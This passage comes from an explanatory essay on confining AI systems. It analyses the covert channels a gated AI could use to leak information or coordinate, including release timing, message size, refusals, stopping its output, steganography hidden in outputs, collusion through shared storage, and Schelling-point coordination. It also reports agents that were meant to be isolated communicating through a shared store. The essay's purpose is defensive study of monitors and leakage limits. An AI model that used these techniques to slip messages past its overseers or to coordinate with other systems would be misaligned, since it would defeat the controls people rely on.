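Replay and proofs establish that F produced y, but they do not check F itself, which in these schemes includes the model. Rinberg and colleagues state in a footnote that their method gives no protection if a model reveals its own weights as intended behaviour. They were addressing a trusted model on an untrusted server, whereas a gatekeeper faces an untrusted model even if the server is honest.

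Suppose training has left the factory's model with a tendency to output strategy 3 whenever the private maintenance records mention a certain fault. The replay will output strategy 3 too, so every token will match and any proof will be valid. An outsider who knows about the tendency will still learn something about the fault. The seed cannot prevent this, because the tendency was in the weights before anyone drew the seed.

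The checks still limit what such a model can reveal. A verified output depends only on the weights, the input and the random numbers, so it cannot carry other data on the server. If the input is public, the only secrets it can reveal are those the model learned in training. Looking for a bias in the weights may not help, because Rinberg and colleagues cite work showing that somebody who controls the randomness used in training can plant a hidden behaviour that no efficient test can detect.

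If the model does read private data, publishing the random numbers can increase the leak. Suppose a secret bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, raises the probability of output A from 0.5 to 0.6. The model outputs A if the random number u is below that probability, and B otherwise. An observer who sees only the output learns about 0.007 bits on average. An observer who also knows u, and understands how the model behaves, learns the secret bit whenever u lies between 0.5 and 0.6. That happens one time in ten, so the average leak rises to 0.1 bits, nearly fourteen times as much. The operator can avoid this by giving the seed only to the verifier, but outsiders then have to trust the verifier that the output was chosen at random.

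## Timing, size and refusals as signals

Replay can confirm every word of an output, but not when the output appears. If someone watching the factory can tell in which second of a particular minute each plan arrives, the AI can choose among 60 release times, which can carry up to log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9 bits per plan. This is nearly three times the capacity of the four strategies, or about 590 bits over a day's 100 plans. An observer with a clock accurate to a millisecond can distinguish 60,000 release times, which can carry up to 15.9 bits per plan.

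If the gate holds every plan until the end of the minute, the release time carries no information, although the observer can still see whether a plan came out. Christiano's filter followed the same rule, always reporting after exactly ten minutes. The rule delays fast jobs, so a plan that is ready after two seconds waits another 58. The operator also has to set the deadline late enough for the slowest job that matters to finish.

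### Message length

A message's length can leak information to an outsider who sees only encrypted traffic, because encryption usually leaves the size visible. If messages range from 1 to 1,000 characters, the length of each can carry up to 10 bits. Padding every message to 1,000 characters removes this channel. Padding each message to the next power of two usually adds fewer characters and never doubles the length, but it leaves 11 possible sizes, which can carry up to 3.5 bits. For someone who can read the output, length adds no further capacity, because outputs of different lengths are already counted as different outputs.

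Even a fixed text can leak information if the sender decides how to divide it into packets. A 21-character message has 20 places where a break could fall, so there are 2²⁰ ways to divide it, and the choice among them can carry 20 bits. The gate should therefore divide the text into packets itself.

### Refusals and silence

Even when only one plan is valid, an AI that can cause visible refusals can send up to one bit per plan, or 100 bits a day at 100 plans a day. Visible retries raise this limit. An AI with 16 attempts can succeed on any one of them or fail them all, which gives 17 possible outcomes, or 4.1 bits. If the number of attempts is unlimited, the number of bits has no upper bound. A gate that hides failed attempts and reports only at the deadline reduces the limit to one bit per plan again.

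The operator can further reduce the information leaked through refusals by taking the AI out of service after its first refusal. An observer of 100 plans then sees at most one refusal, in one of 100 positions, so there are 101 possible outcomes and the refusals carry at most 6.7 bits over the whole day. Honest systems also make mistakes, so an operator might prefer to allow three refusals before stopping. That raises the limit to 17.3 bits, still far below the 100 bits possible with unlimited refusals.

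Refusals also pass information inwards, from the checker to the AI. A bare "no" can give the AI at most one bit per attempt, while an error message drawn from 1,000 possible messages can give it about 10. Developers want detailed messages because an AI can repair its proof sooner if the message identifies the step that failed. But the same details could help an AI more quickly find harmful outputs that the specification wrongly permits. If the checker consults private data, its messages may reveal that data too. The gate can send the details to the operator's log and only the verdict to the AI, but the AI will then make more failed attempts. This gives less protection if the checker's code is public, since the AI may be able to run its own copy.

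An AI can also signal by stopping its output. Many tools for analysing information flow ignore whether a program finishes, so they accept one that loops forever if a secret bit is 1 and stops if it is 0. The usual justification was that a program run once leaks at most one bit this way. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues (2008), in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, showed that this limit does not hold for programs that produce output as they run. Such a program can print zeros one at a time and hang when their number reaches the secret, so an observer can learn the secret by counting the zeros. A program like this can leak a 32-bit number in under six seconds.

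This channel leaks long secrets slowly. A program that prints up to n identical outputs has n + 1 possible stopping points, so it leaks at most log₂(n + 1) bits, and each further bit roughly doubles the number of outputs needed. Askarov and colleagues proved that an attacker can do no better than this kind of brute force. If all secrets are equally likely, an attacker who sees any feasible amount of output gains only a negligible advantage in guessing a long one. A random 128-bit key is therefore safe from this channel, but a program can leak a four-digit PIN with only about 10,000 outputs.

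Running many processes at once weakens the protection, because the leakage grows in proportion to their number. A hundred AI agents, each of which either stalls or continues, can together send 100 bits. If an AI stalls, the gate can treat the missed deadline as a refusal and count it towards the same allowance.

### Taking away the clock

A deadline at the gate does not stop programs from signaling to each other through the speed of a shared machine. To read such a signal, the receiver must compare the machine's speed with a clock. According to Purdue University's lecture slides, Lipner's 1975 reply to Lampson considered letting each program see only a virtual time that depends on its own activity. The clock might, for example, advance one tick for every million instructions the program executes. If another program slows the machine, this clock slows too, so the program does not detect the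 slowdown.

Lipner was unsure that this could work, because users can also tell time from outside the system. Someone with a wristwatch can see that an answer came late. Hook (2007) notes in *Confinement* that Lipner thought it would take unreasonable resources, although he believed designers could close storage and legitimate channels with few.

Much later, Cock, Ge and colleagues tested a related defence on seL4. The defence makes the scheduler switch between programs after a set number of instructions instead of a set time. Their evaluation used 2,000 hours of measurements.

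Engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation designed the VAX security kernel to run several virtual machines on one computer and to meet the US government's highest security rating. They tried making every clock available to a program noisy, using a set of techniques called fuzzy time (Hu, 1992).

The main worry was the bus, the shared connection between the processors and memory. Each millisecond, a sending program could signal 1 by flooding the bus with requests or 0 by leaving it idle. A receiver on another processor could read about 1,000 bits per second by timing its own requests. Gray explains in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* how fuzzy time interferes with this. The kernel intercepts everything that could serve as a clock, including timer signals, completed disk operations and incoming data, and delivers it only at the next tick of a randomly timed clock. The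 ticks average 20 milliseconds apart, so the receiver gets about 50 readings per second instead of 1,000 or more.

The sender could put more information into each reading by using more signal levels, but the information per reading grows only with the logarithm of the number of levels, while a slower clock reduces the data rate proportionally. Each processor also has its own random clock, so the sender does not know when the receiver's next reading begins. In Digital's tests, the channel fell below 10 bits per second, and fuzzy time used 5 to 6 per cent of processor capacity.

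Gray objected that these tests showed only how fast one team had managed to send. A working attack at 10 bits per second proves that the capacity is at least that high, but a cleverer attacker might send faster. Finding the true capacity means finding the best probability distribution over everything the sender might do. Even a tenth of a second allows 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of busy and idle milliseconds, and both Hu and Gray thought the calculation intractable. Gray's caution seems justified, because Trostle (1993) found a covert channel of roughly 50 bits per second in a mathematical model of a fuzzy-time system, although a redesigned scheduler could reduce or close it.

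Fuzzy time also deprives programs of an accurate clock, which rules it out for some real-time work. Each disk request waits for one random tick on its way out and another on its way back, and the published tests did not report the effect on response times. The kernel needed random numbers so quickly that its designers accepted a lower-quality generator, and an attacker who could predict its output could undo much of the protection.

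Gray's alternative gives programs accurate clocks but switches the bus at random between ordinary sharing and a secure mode. The operator can calculate how much capacity each setting leaves the bus channel, and can close that channel completely by always using the secure mode.

### The Pump

The replies that make communication reliable can also carry signals. Suppose a public computer sends messages to a secret one, and no information is allowed to flow back. The public computer still needs an acknowledgement of each message to determine whether to resend it, so the secret computer can signal by choosing when to acknowledge. A boxed AI that reads a public data feed can signal the same way if the computer sending the feed can measure how quickly the AI accepts each item.

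Long delays cost the sender time, which limits this channel even when the set of possible delays is infinite. Let θ be the shortest possible delay. If the sender uses only the delays θ and 2θ, the number N(k) of different signals that take a total time k satisfies

N(k) = N(k − θ) + N(k − 2θ).

N follows the Fibonacci rule and grows by a factor of about 1.618 in every period θ, so the capacity is log₂ 1.618 = 0.69 bits per θ. Allowing every multiple of θ raises the capacity only to 1 bit per θ. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) therefore takes 1/O as the worst case, where O is the fixed time that any acknowledgement needs.

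Their device, developed at the US Naval Research Laboratory, sits between the two computers and stores up to n messages. It acknowledges each message itself as soon as it has stored it, so the secret computer can affect the timing directly only when the store is full. To keep that from happening, the Pump adds a random delay to each acknowledgement. The average added delay is

A = H − O − qs,

where H is the average time the secret computer took to accept its last m messages, q is the probability that the store is full, and s is the average wait for space when it is. The public computer's total average wait is then H, so it sends about as fast as the secret computer receives.

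The random delays follow an exponential distribution, in which longer delays are less likely but there is no maximum. If there were a maximum, the secret computer could cause a longer delay, and the public computer would immediately recognise it as a signal.

If the secret computer slows down to fill the store, it also raises H, which delays every later acknowledgement and so slows the computer's signalling. Kang and Moskowitz conclude that the capacity falls from 1/O to at most 1/(nO) if m is at least n. If an acknowledgement takes a millisecond and the store holds 100 messages, the limit drops from 1,000 bits per second to 10. When nobody is trying to signal, the Pump barely reduces throughput, because the public computer could not have kept sending messages faster than the secret one accepted them.

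Kang and Moskowitz analysed three attacks on the Pump. For the one in which the secret computer signals only by shifting the average, they gave reasons for the bound but did not fully prove it. They also judged, without proof, that combining the attacks would not help an attacker much.

### Predictive mitigation

A gate's fixed deadline must be long enough for its slowest task. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) instead describes a mitigator that adapts the deadline and limits what each change can reveal. It predicts when each output will be ready and never releases it before then. As long as every output is ready by its predicted time, an observer sees only the schedule. When an output is late, the mitigator switches to a slower schedule, for instance by doubling the time it allows.

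The observer learns something only from these switches. A period between two switches can end after any number of outputs from 0 to M, so each period has at most M + 1 possible endings. Doubling keeps the number of periods small: a schedule that starts at one second passes a minute after six switches. With one kind of task and a longest running time of T, the leakage is at most

log₂(M + 1) × (log₂(T + 1) + 1) bits.

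For the factory, with T = 60 seconds and M = 100 plans, the bound is 46 bits, compared with about 590 if the AI chooses the release times freely. Over 100,000 plans, the bound rises to only 115 bits, while free choice would allow about 590,000.

If nobody knows the longest running time, T has to be the total time the system has been running. There cannot be more outputs than clock ticks, so the bound grows no faster than roughly the square of log₂ T. Running for a billion ticks instead of a million raises the bound from about 420 bits to about 920.

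Real services handle many kinds of request, and one slow kind should not delay all the others. Zhang, Askarov and Myers, in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, keep separate predictions for R types of request. Each type can miss l predictions at its own expense before its further misses slow the whole system. The limit becomes

log₂(M + 1) × ((R − 1)(l + 1) + log₂(T + 1) + 1) bits.

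They tested this with l = 5 on a web page that required 49 requests, using a browser's 300-second timeout as T. The first and last leakage figures here come from putting those values into the formula.

| How they grouped the requests | Types | Loading time | Limit for 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| By host | 2 | Almost tripled | About 250 bits |
| By host and file type | 7 | About 30% longer | Under 850 bits |
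| Each address separately | 49 | About 30% longer | About 4,900 bits |

Grouping by host and file type works best here, because finer groups leak more without loading the page any faster. A gatekeeper could similarly group tasks by their public descriptions. It must not use private records to predict a task's timing, or the schedule would leak them.

The limit applies to total leakage and does not protect every secret equally. If a rare fault in the maintenance records makes the AI run far longer than usual, the first late plan may reveal that fault. Some operators will therefore prefer a fixed deadline even though it is slower.

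### What encrypted chats reveal

Measurements of chatbot traffic show how much size and timing can reveal by accident. Most chatbots send a reply in small pieces while the model is still generating it. Web encryption adds a constant to the size of each piece, so anyone on the same network can see the sequence of sizes and the gaps between them.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tested whether the size and timing of encrypted traffic are enough to identify the topic of a conversation. They sent 28 commercial models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, each up to 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the traffic and tested them on 20 wordings the classifiers had not seen.

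The main score combines the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic with the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100 per cent. The best classifier scored above 97 per cent for 17 of the 28 models and 71 per cent for the most resistant one. Size was usually more informative than timing. For Mistral Large, one classifier scored 100 per cent from sizes alone but only 64 per cent from timing alone. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent about 18 tokens at a time, timing was slightly more informative than size.

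McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how well a government or internet provider could find conversations about money laundering if only one in 10,000 were on that topic. For 17 models, they projected that it could find 5 to 20 per cent of those conversations with no false alarms. They note that this is an extrapolation from data in which nearly half the conversations were about money laundering. Real traffic is also more varied than their data, which compared one topic with a list of general questions. On the other hand, the classifiers improved with more training data, and an observer could combine several conversations by the same user.

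The paper also reviews earlier leaks. Weiss and colleagues used the sizes of encrypted pieces to reconstruct plausible versions of the replies. Carlini and Nasr exploited a technique that generates predictable words faster, and Zheng and colleagues detected other users' prompts from the faster answers a shared cache produces. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie used only the total response time, because translating into one language can take more tokens than translating into another.

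In all these cases the signal is a side effect of how companies run their models. The experiments show that outsiders can read it, but they give no evidence that any model shapes its replies to send messages, and they don't measure the channel's capacity. A deliberate sender could choose patterns that are easier to tell apart than those of two ordinary topics, but it could do so only through word choice and length, because the server's software controls how the reply is packaged.

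The three defences that McDonald and Bar Or tried all helped, though none removed the leak. These are the results for GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was both vulnerable and hard to protect:

| Defence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding text of random length to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting dummy packets at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% |

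Sending tokens in groups worked much better for most of the other models tested. Dummy packets don't slow the reply, but they double or triple the traffic. Padding each piece by a random amount adds little overhead, but it doesn't change the timing, and a classifier can still find patterns in the total size. Random padding is a form of noise, which Lampson warned slows a channel without closing it.

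After McDonald and Bar Or notified the companies in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding, which the network company Cloudflare had adopted in 2024 in response to Weiss and colleagues. McDonald and Bar Or thought current techniques probably no longer posed a practical risk to the padded traffic. Some other providers declined to act or never replied.

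A gatekeeper can avoid most of this problem because it has to check the whole output before releasing any of it. Outside observers never see the sizes of individual pieces or the gaps between them, so only the total size and the release time still need to be fixed. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes both measures in its design for an operating system for AI agents. The system's gateway pads and paces everything an agent sends out, and its kernel allocates processor time in fixed slices so that agents have less opportunity to signal through the machine's load. Holding back the output means the user can't see the answer appear word by word, which matters in a chat but hardly at all for a maintenance plan.

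## Steganography and coordination between filtered systems

If a gate pads every output and releases it on schedule, the AI can signal only through the content. The simplest remedy would be for the gate to read the content and block any output that hides a message. Cryptographers have studied for decades how well a reader can detect such messages, and their results are mostly discouraging.

### The prisoners' problem

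In 1983 Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories, described two accomplices in separate cells who want to plan an escape but can only send letters through the warden's agents. The warden lets a letter through if he can read it and it looks harmless. He also hopes to deceive one of the prisoners by forging or altering a letter. The prisoners expect this, so they will write only if they can authenticate their letters. To plan the escape, they must hide a second message in letters that the warden will read and approve. Simmons called this hidden means of communication a subliminal channel.

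Simmons had encountered the problem in arms control. He recalled in *The history of subliminal channels* (1998) that in 1978 the United States was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. ScienceBlogs (2018) describes the plan, known as the missile shell game. Trucks would constantly travel between the silos, some carrying missiles and others dummies, and no more than 100 silos would hold a missile. Each silo would contain a sealed unit with a sensor and a cryptographic module built by the Soviets. When the Soviets queried it, the unit would reply "missile" or "no missile", with a signature that the Soviets could verify and the Americans could not forge.

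Experts had already approved the protocol when it reached Sandia, which was helping with the hardware. Simmons noticed that the Soviet module could hide extra information in its signatures. The Americans would read every reply and find only the agreed words, while the Soviets used the hidden bits to learn where the missiles were. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000. The National Security Agency accepted that this would work in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. The United States never used the shell game because of its cost, according to Simmons. Some of the history is uncertain, because Simmons wrote it down about 20 years later, and a reader of the blog doubted that the treaty limited Minuteman missiles.

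*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains the weakness using a nuclear test ban treaty. The country that houses the monitoring equipment, the host, decrypts and checks each message before passing it on. The inspecting country has to be sure that the host has not forged anything. If each message has two valid encrypted forms, the host finds the text it expected whichever form it decrypts. The inspectors can tell the two forms apart, so they learn one extra bit. The host is in the same position as a gatekeeper that accepts both A and B.

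In the earliest versions, hidden bits made messages easier to forge. If a message carries r bits of authentication, a forger who picks an encrypted message at random has one chance in 2ʳ of success, and hiding k bits reduces the authentication to r − k bits. With 16 bits of authentication, hiding 6 raises the forger's chance from 1 in 65,536 to 1 in 1,024. Digital signatures removed this problem. Simmons showed that two new signature schemes could carry a hidden message as long as the visible one without making the signatures easier for outsiders to forge. By 1998 the most popular schemes could conceal a couple of hundred bits per signature.

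### How well a message can hide

Christian Cachin, a cryptographer, proposed a way to measure this in 1998. Let Q(y) be the probability that an honest sender produces the output y, and P(y) the probability that a sender with something to hide produces it. Cachin's measure is the relative entropy

D(Q‖P) = Σᵧ Q(y) log₂(Q(y) / P(y)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Dalrymple wanted to keep small, with the two distributions swapped. If it is at most ε bits, a warden who never accuses an honest sender will miss a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−ε), which is about 93 per cent for ε = 0.1.

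This warden can detect hidden messages more reliably by observing more traffic. The divergences of independent messages add up, so after 100 such messages ε is 10, and the guaranteed chance of escaping notice is only about 1 in 1,000. If ε is exactly zero, however, P and Q are the same distribution, and seeing more messages doesn't help.

A sender can make a hidden message statistically undetectable. Suppose an honest AI tosses a fair coin to choose between outputs A and B. A signalling AI can encrypt its message with a random key as long as the message, then use each encrypted bit to choose between A and B. It will also send A and B equally often, in no discernible pattern. A receiver with the key learns one bit from each output, but nobody else can distinguish this AI from the honest one.

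Ordinary text is much less regular than a series of coin tosses, but Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, proved a similar result for almost any kind of message, against wardens with limited computing power. They assumed that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and they underlie most modern cryptography. The sender and receiver must share a secret key, and the sender must be able to sample what an ordinary sender might write next. Ordinary messages must also be unpredictable enough that, whatever came before, no possible next block has a probability of one half or more.

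Under these assumptions, a sender can hide messages so well that no efficient warden does noticeably better than guessing. This holds even if the warden collects as many ordinary messages as he has time for and chooses the messages that the sender has to hide. Hopper and colleagues also showed that undetectable steganography is possible exactly when one-way functions exist, so a general method for catching hidden messages would also break most modern encryption.

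Hopper and colleagues considered the sampling assumption the weakest in practice. A person cannot write several independent replies to the same letter, and a real warden could exploit that. The assumption fits a language model better, because a computer can run the model repeatedly from the same starting text. Experiments cited in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, mostly on models since superseded, found that language models could hide simple messages and were rapidly improving at it.

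### What inspection can still do

Inspection still helps somewhat, because a sender that wants to avoid detection has to imitate honest behaviour. Suppose an honest AI would choose the factory's first strategy 97 per cent of the time and each of the other three 1 per cent of the time. An AI that doesn't care about detection can send 2 bits per plan. If its choices have to match the honest frequencies, it can send at most the entropy of those frequencies, which is about 0.24 bits per plan, or about 24 bits over 100 plans instead of 200.

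But the operator can rely on the lower figure only if they know how an honest AI would behave, and there may be no honest version of the system to compare it with. The operator also needs enough outputs to notice a difference in frequencies, but seven plans are enough to leak a four-digit PIN. The limit of log₂ M bits holds from the first output and requires no knowledge of honest behaviour. So a gatekeeper can use inspection to supplement a limit on the AI's choices, but not to replace it.

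### The argument that a gate can read what outsiders can

The commenter in the 2024 LessWrong thread expected a gate to detect any message that outsiders can interpret. That is right for codes a stranger could work out. A gate could check whether the first letters of an AI's sentences spell out a message, and it could check for any other code its designers thought of. The commenter was also right that a message needs a receiver, and a valve that opens when the plan specifies will not decode one.

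But if the sender and receiver share a random 128-bit key, the receiver decodes the text in one attempt, while the gate would have to search about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. At a billion billion keys per second, trying them all would take about 11 trillion years. If the key is as long as the message, even trying every key would not reveal the message, because every possible message of that length appears under some key and nothing distinguishes the real one.

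Two copies of the same model might derive a shared secret from their weights. The operator also has those weights and can show the output to a third copy to see how it reacts, but that copy may not react if it detects that it is being tested.

Preventing AI systems from sharing a secret in advance may not be enough to stop hidden communication either. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* cites a 2026 result by Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, which shows that two parties can agree on a secret key during an ordinary-looking conversation if their messages are unpredictable enough. This key exchange requires messages in both directions, so an operator can block it by keeping the receiver's replies from the AI. However, an AI that already knows a receiver's public key could still send hidden messages one way.

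Vaikuntanathan and Zamir's method doesn't protect the two parties from impostors, which is the same weakness Simmons's warden hoped to exploit. Overseers of AI systems can therefore pose as a collaborator and see whether a system responds. But as the same note points out, this test stops working once the systems can authenticate each other, which is why Simmons's prisoners insisted on authentication.

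Another proposal in the LessWrong thread fits the theory better: limiting the total number of bits that the gate cannot account for.

### Wardens who rewrite messages

A warden can also change letters before delivering them. During the Second World War, postal censors crossed out long strings of digits and often deleted innocent-looking sentences at random, in case they contained a code. Cryptographers call a warden who alters messages an active warden.

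The effect depends on how much the warden may change. Hopper and colleagues proved that hidden messages can, in principle, survive if the changes stay within a known limit, such as 1 per cent of the bits. They needed to assume a limit because a warden who replaces every message with a fresh ordinary one destroys anything hidden in the originals.

Replacing everything also destroys the visible message. Suppose the factory's gate selects half the plans at random and replaces the AI's strategy in each with one drawn at random from all four. The gate then outputs the AI's choice 62.5 per cent of the time and each of the other three strategies 12.5 per cent of the time. This reduces the capacity from 2 bits per plan to about 0.45, but three plans in eight now use a strategy that the AI did not recommend. If the gate replaces the strategy in every plan, the capacity falls to zero and asking the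 AI which strategy to use becomes pointless.

Rewriting has no such drawback when the alternatives are equivalent, and a reverse firewall is an active warden for those cases. Prose is harder because a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the meaning, so it can disrupt a hidden message that depends on particular words and leave one that depends on the meaning. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* cites a 2025 study which found that even simple paraphrasing made outputs significantly less useful. The operator also has to trust the paraphraser. If it is another language model, it could signal through its own choice of words.

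### Games without collusion

The receiver of a hidden message may be another AI behind its own gate. Two such systems can coordinate through the messages their gates accept, through shared storage, or without communicating at all. Cryptographers have studied the first of these most closely, largely because of card games.

People can play poker over a network without a dealer if their computers deal the cards by exchanging encrypted messages. Early protocols kept each hand secret from the other players, but two cheats could still tell each other their cards. The designers assumed that cheats could always find some other way to talk. Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005), in *Collusion-Free Protocols*, considered players who have no other way to talk, and found that they could still communicate through the protocol's own messages. Encryption needs random numbers, and cheats can hide information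 in messages that look random. Lepinski et al. concluded that nobody can detect these hidden messages but that a protocol can prevent them.

The protocol has two stages. Before the game, the players generate all the random numbers they will need and commit to them, so that nobody can change them later. Cheating players can hide messages at this stage, but they have no cards yet, so they can tell each other only what they could have told each other beforehand. During the game, a player's move and committed random numbers determine the only valid message. The player must prove that the message is correct, and there is only one valid proof. If anyone sends anything else, the honest players stop the game.

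Each player makes these proofs with a secret key. If an accomplice knew the key, the proofs could reveal the player's cards, so cheats must not be able to agree on their keys beforehand. The protocol prevents this by making each player's key depend on random strings that the other players supply in sealed physical envelopes. Everyone puts their envelopes on the table before anyone opens one. As long as one player is honest, no accomplice can predict the key.

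The moves of the game can still carry information. Lepinski and colleagues describe a game in which player 1 sees three cards, each equally likely to be red or black, and publicly guesses the colour of the first. Player 2, who has seen none of them, then guesses the colour of the second. If the two could talk secretly, both would always be right. Without secret talk, player 1 can reveal the second card's colour by guessing that colour for the first card, but will then be wrong half the time. If player 1 always guesses correctly, player 2 will be right only half the time. An AI that signals through its choice of strategy similarly sacrifices performance if the strategies differ in quality, but not if they are equally good.

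Lepinski and colleagues proved that their general result depends on three conditions:

- The players need some physically private channel, such as the envelopes.
- The game has to be finite, so that the moves can carry only a known number of bits. The designers can then make the keys long enough that leaking so few bits about them is useless.
- Every player's moves must be public. Poker qualifies if everyone sees which cards a player exchanges, but not if the others learn only how many.

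Even then, players can agree on tactics beforehand, compare notes afterwards, or signal by coughing or by timing their messages.

Few AI tasks have a fixed list of moves, as poker does. Tailor's protocol for AI agents comes closest, with a choice of coded content in place of a choice of moves.

### A mediator in place of envelopes

*Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model*, by Alwen, Katz and colleagues, replaces the envelopes with a mediator through whom all messages pass. The mediator sends each player a copy of every message, sealed with new random numbers, so a player who hides something in a message cannot pass it to an accomplice. The players' programs can calculate the result of the game without opening the copies. The mediator is therefore an active warden whose rewriting does not change the result. If the mediator is dishonest, cheating players can collude through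 it, but honest players keep the usual guarantees of privacy and correctness.

In an earlier version, a player could also signal by choosing when to quit. This could convey about log₂ r bits in a protocol with r rounds, or about 10 bits in 1,000 rounds, and that version's designers thought the leak was unavoidable. Alwen and colleagues reduced it to one bit. If someone quits, the mediator continues with dummy messages, and the other players learn only at the end that somebody quit, not who or when. A gate that conceals failed attempts until a deadline similarly limits how much information refusals can convey.

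A real-life example of a mediator is the auctioneer in an auction held by an Israeli health fund. The fund searched the bidders, who came from insurance companies, for phones, because a mediator cannot prevent collusion between people who can call each other. It then put the bidders in separate rooms, and the auctioneer went from room to room collecting bids.

### Shared storage

AI systems may also communicate by other routes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through a shared software store.

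In Lampson's terms, such a store is a storage channel, and his remedy is to find and close it. If the systems need the store for their work, the operator can put a gate in front of it and count what passes through as output. Without either measure, a limit on the systems' official outputs does little to restrict communication between them. A shared file of 1,000 bytes can carry 8,000 bits each time one system writes it and another reads it. That is more than twice what the factory's AI could send in a day with every choice in its plans left open.

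### Coordination without messages

Two systems can make matching choices even when every channel between them is closed. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two of them could not communicate. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Such an obvious choice is now called a Schelling point, or focal point.

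Suppose two AI systems each pick one of ten options and succeed if they pick the same one. If both choose at random, they match 10 per cent of the time. If each picks the most obvious option 90 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the other nine, they match about 81 per cent of the time. Their choices are statistically independent and no information passes between them, so limiting the capacity of the channels between them cannot prevent this coordination.

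Two copies of a model given the same input and the same random numbers will produce the same output, apart from rounding differences. Christiano's critics had this kind of coordination in mind when they suggested that his genies might all withhold the same proofs. More recently, several experiments cited in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* found that language models reliably settled on the same obvious options in coordination games. Preliminary work cited there suggests that agents coordinate better when they have shared records, repeated interactions and common knowledge. An operator might therefore make coordination harder by giving the systems different information and changing which ones work together.

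Coordination of this kind is a particular problem when one AI checks another. Suppose a second copy of the factory's model reviews each plan for waste, which the safety specification does not cover. If both copies favour the same wasteful strategy, the reviewer may approve it without any signal from the copy that wrote the plan. With a single bit passed between them, the copies could also coordinate when to switch from one obvious strategy to another.

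An operator can stop two systems from coordinating on an obvious option by taking away their choice, even where limiting their communication fails. If the operator uses a separate public random number to select each system's option from the ten, the selections match only 10 per cent of the time, whichever option the systems consider obvious.

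## Setting a bandwidth limit

An operator who wants the AI's own judgement cannot replace all its choices with random ones, and machines that share hardware or a network can usually affect each other slightly. Some covert channels therefore remain in most useful systems. The operator can set a leakage budget, which is a declared limit on the bits that may escape per output, per day or in total. To enforce it, the operator must estimate how fast each channel can carry information and slow down any that is too fast.

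### Estimating the rate

The factory's AI sends 100 plans a day whatever the plans contain, so its daily capacity is 100 times the capacity of one plan. In many other channels, some signals take longer to send than others. Jonathan Millen published a method for calculating the capacity of such channels in 1989. Virgil Gligor explains it in the National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), which advised manufacturers on meeting US government security criteria.

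Suppose the sender has several symbols, and symbol i takes tᵢ seconds. Let N(T) be the number of different messages that last exactly T seconds. Every message starts with one of the symbols, so

N(T) = Σᵢ N(T − tᵢ).

For long messages, N(T) grows roughly in proportion to 2^(CT), where C is the capacity in bits per second. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by 2^(CT) gives

Σᵢ 2^(−C tᵢ) = 1.

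With symbols of one and two seconds, 2^C is 1.618 and C is 0.69 bits per second, which matches the earlier result for the Pump's delays θ and 2θ. A sender who used both symbols equally often would send only 0.67 bits per second, because each symbol would carry one bit and take 1.5 seconds on average. The best code uses the short symbol for about 62 per cent of the symbols sent.

The difference is larger when the times are further apart, as in an example from Secure Xenix, a version of Unix built for high security. The system removes a directory only if it is empty. A sender can therefore signal by adding or deleting a file, and the receiver reads the signal by trying to remove the directory. On the test machine, a signal took about half a second when the removal succeeded and about three seconds when it failed.

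The exact times also depend on the previous signal, so Millen's method needs one equation for each state of the directory. The guide gives the resulting capacity as 0.512 bits per second. This seems to be an arithmetic error, because the guide's solution to the equations corresponds to 0.744. A simpler formula that assumes equal numbers of 0s and 1s gives 0.572, so a designer who used it would underestimate the capacity of 0.744 by nearly a quarter.

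Millen's method assumes that the channel has no noise, that nobody else is using the machine and that the two programs need no time to synchronise. Other programs can reduce a channel's capacity by up to about 75 per cent, but the amount depends on how busy the machine is. Gligor therefore told designers to ignore this reduction when calculating the maximum capacity.

### Where the Orange Book's limits came from

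The best-known limits come from the US Defense Department's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, first published in 1983 and known as the Orange Book. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* describes channels below one bit per second as acceptable in most settings. It also advises manufacturers to provide, where possible, a way to audit any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds, so that administrators can detect and correct serious leaks.

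The guideline calls a bandwidth above 100 bits per second high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It says that calling a system secure is inappropriate if the system can leak data as fast as a common device normally prints it. It accepts slower channels because many are deeply embedded in the system's design, and closing them could make the system much slower for legitimate users.

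None of these figures depends on what the system protects. The 1993 guide concedes that no specific policy justifies the limits of 0.1 and 1 bit per second. Millen later recalled that those terminals were teletypes, and that hardware channels of thousands of bits per second had since proved nearly unavoidable. He also asked how long a 512-bit encryption key would stay secret at 1 bit per second, a rate that would leak the whole key in less than nine minutes.

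### Delay, noise and audit

Designers can close some channels by giving each security level its own share of a resource such as memory. For channels they cannot close, the guide describes three measures: delay, noise and audit.

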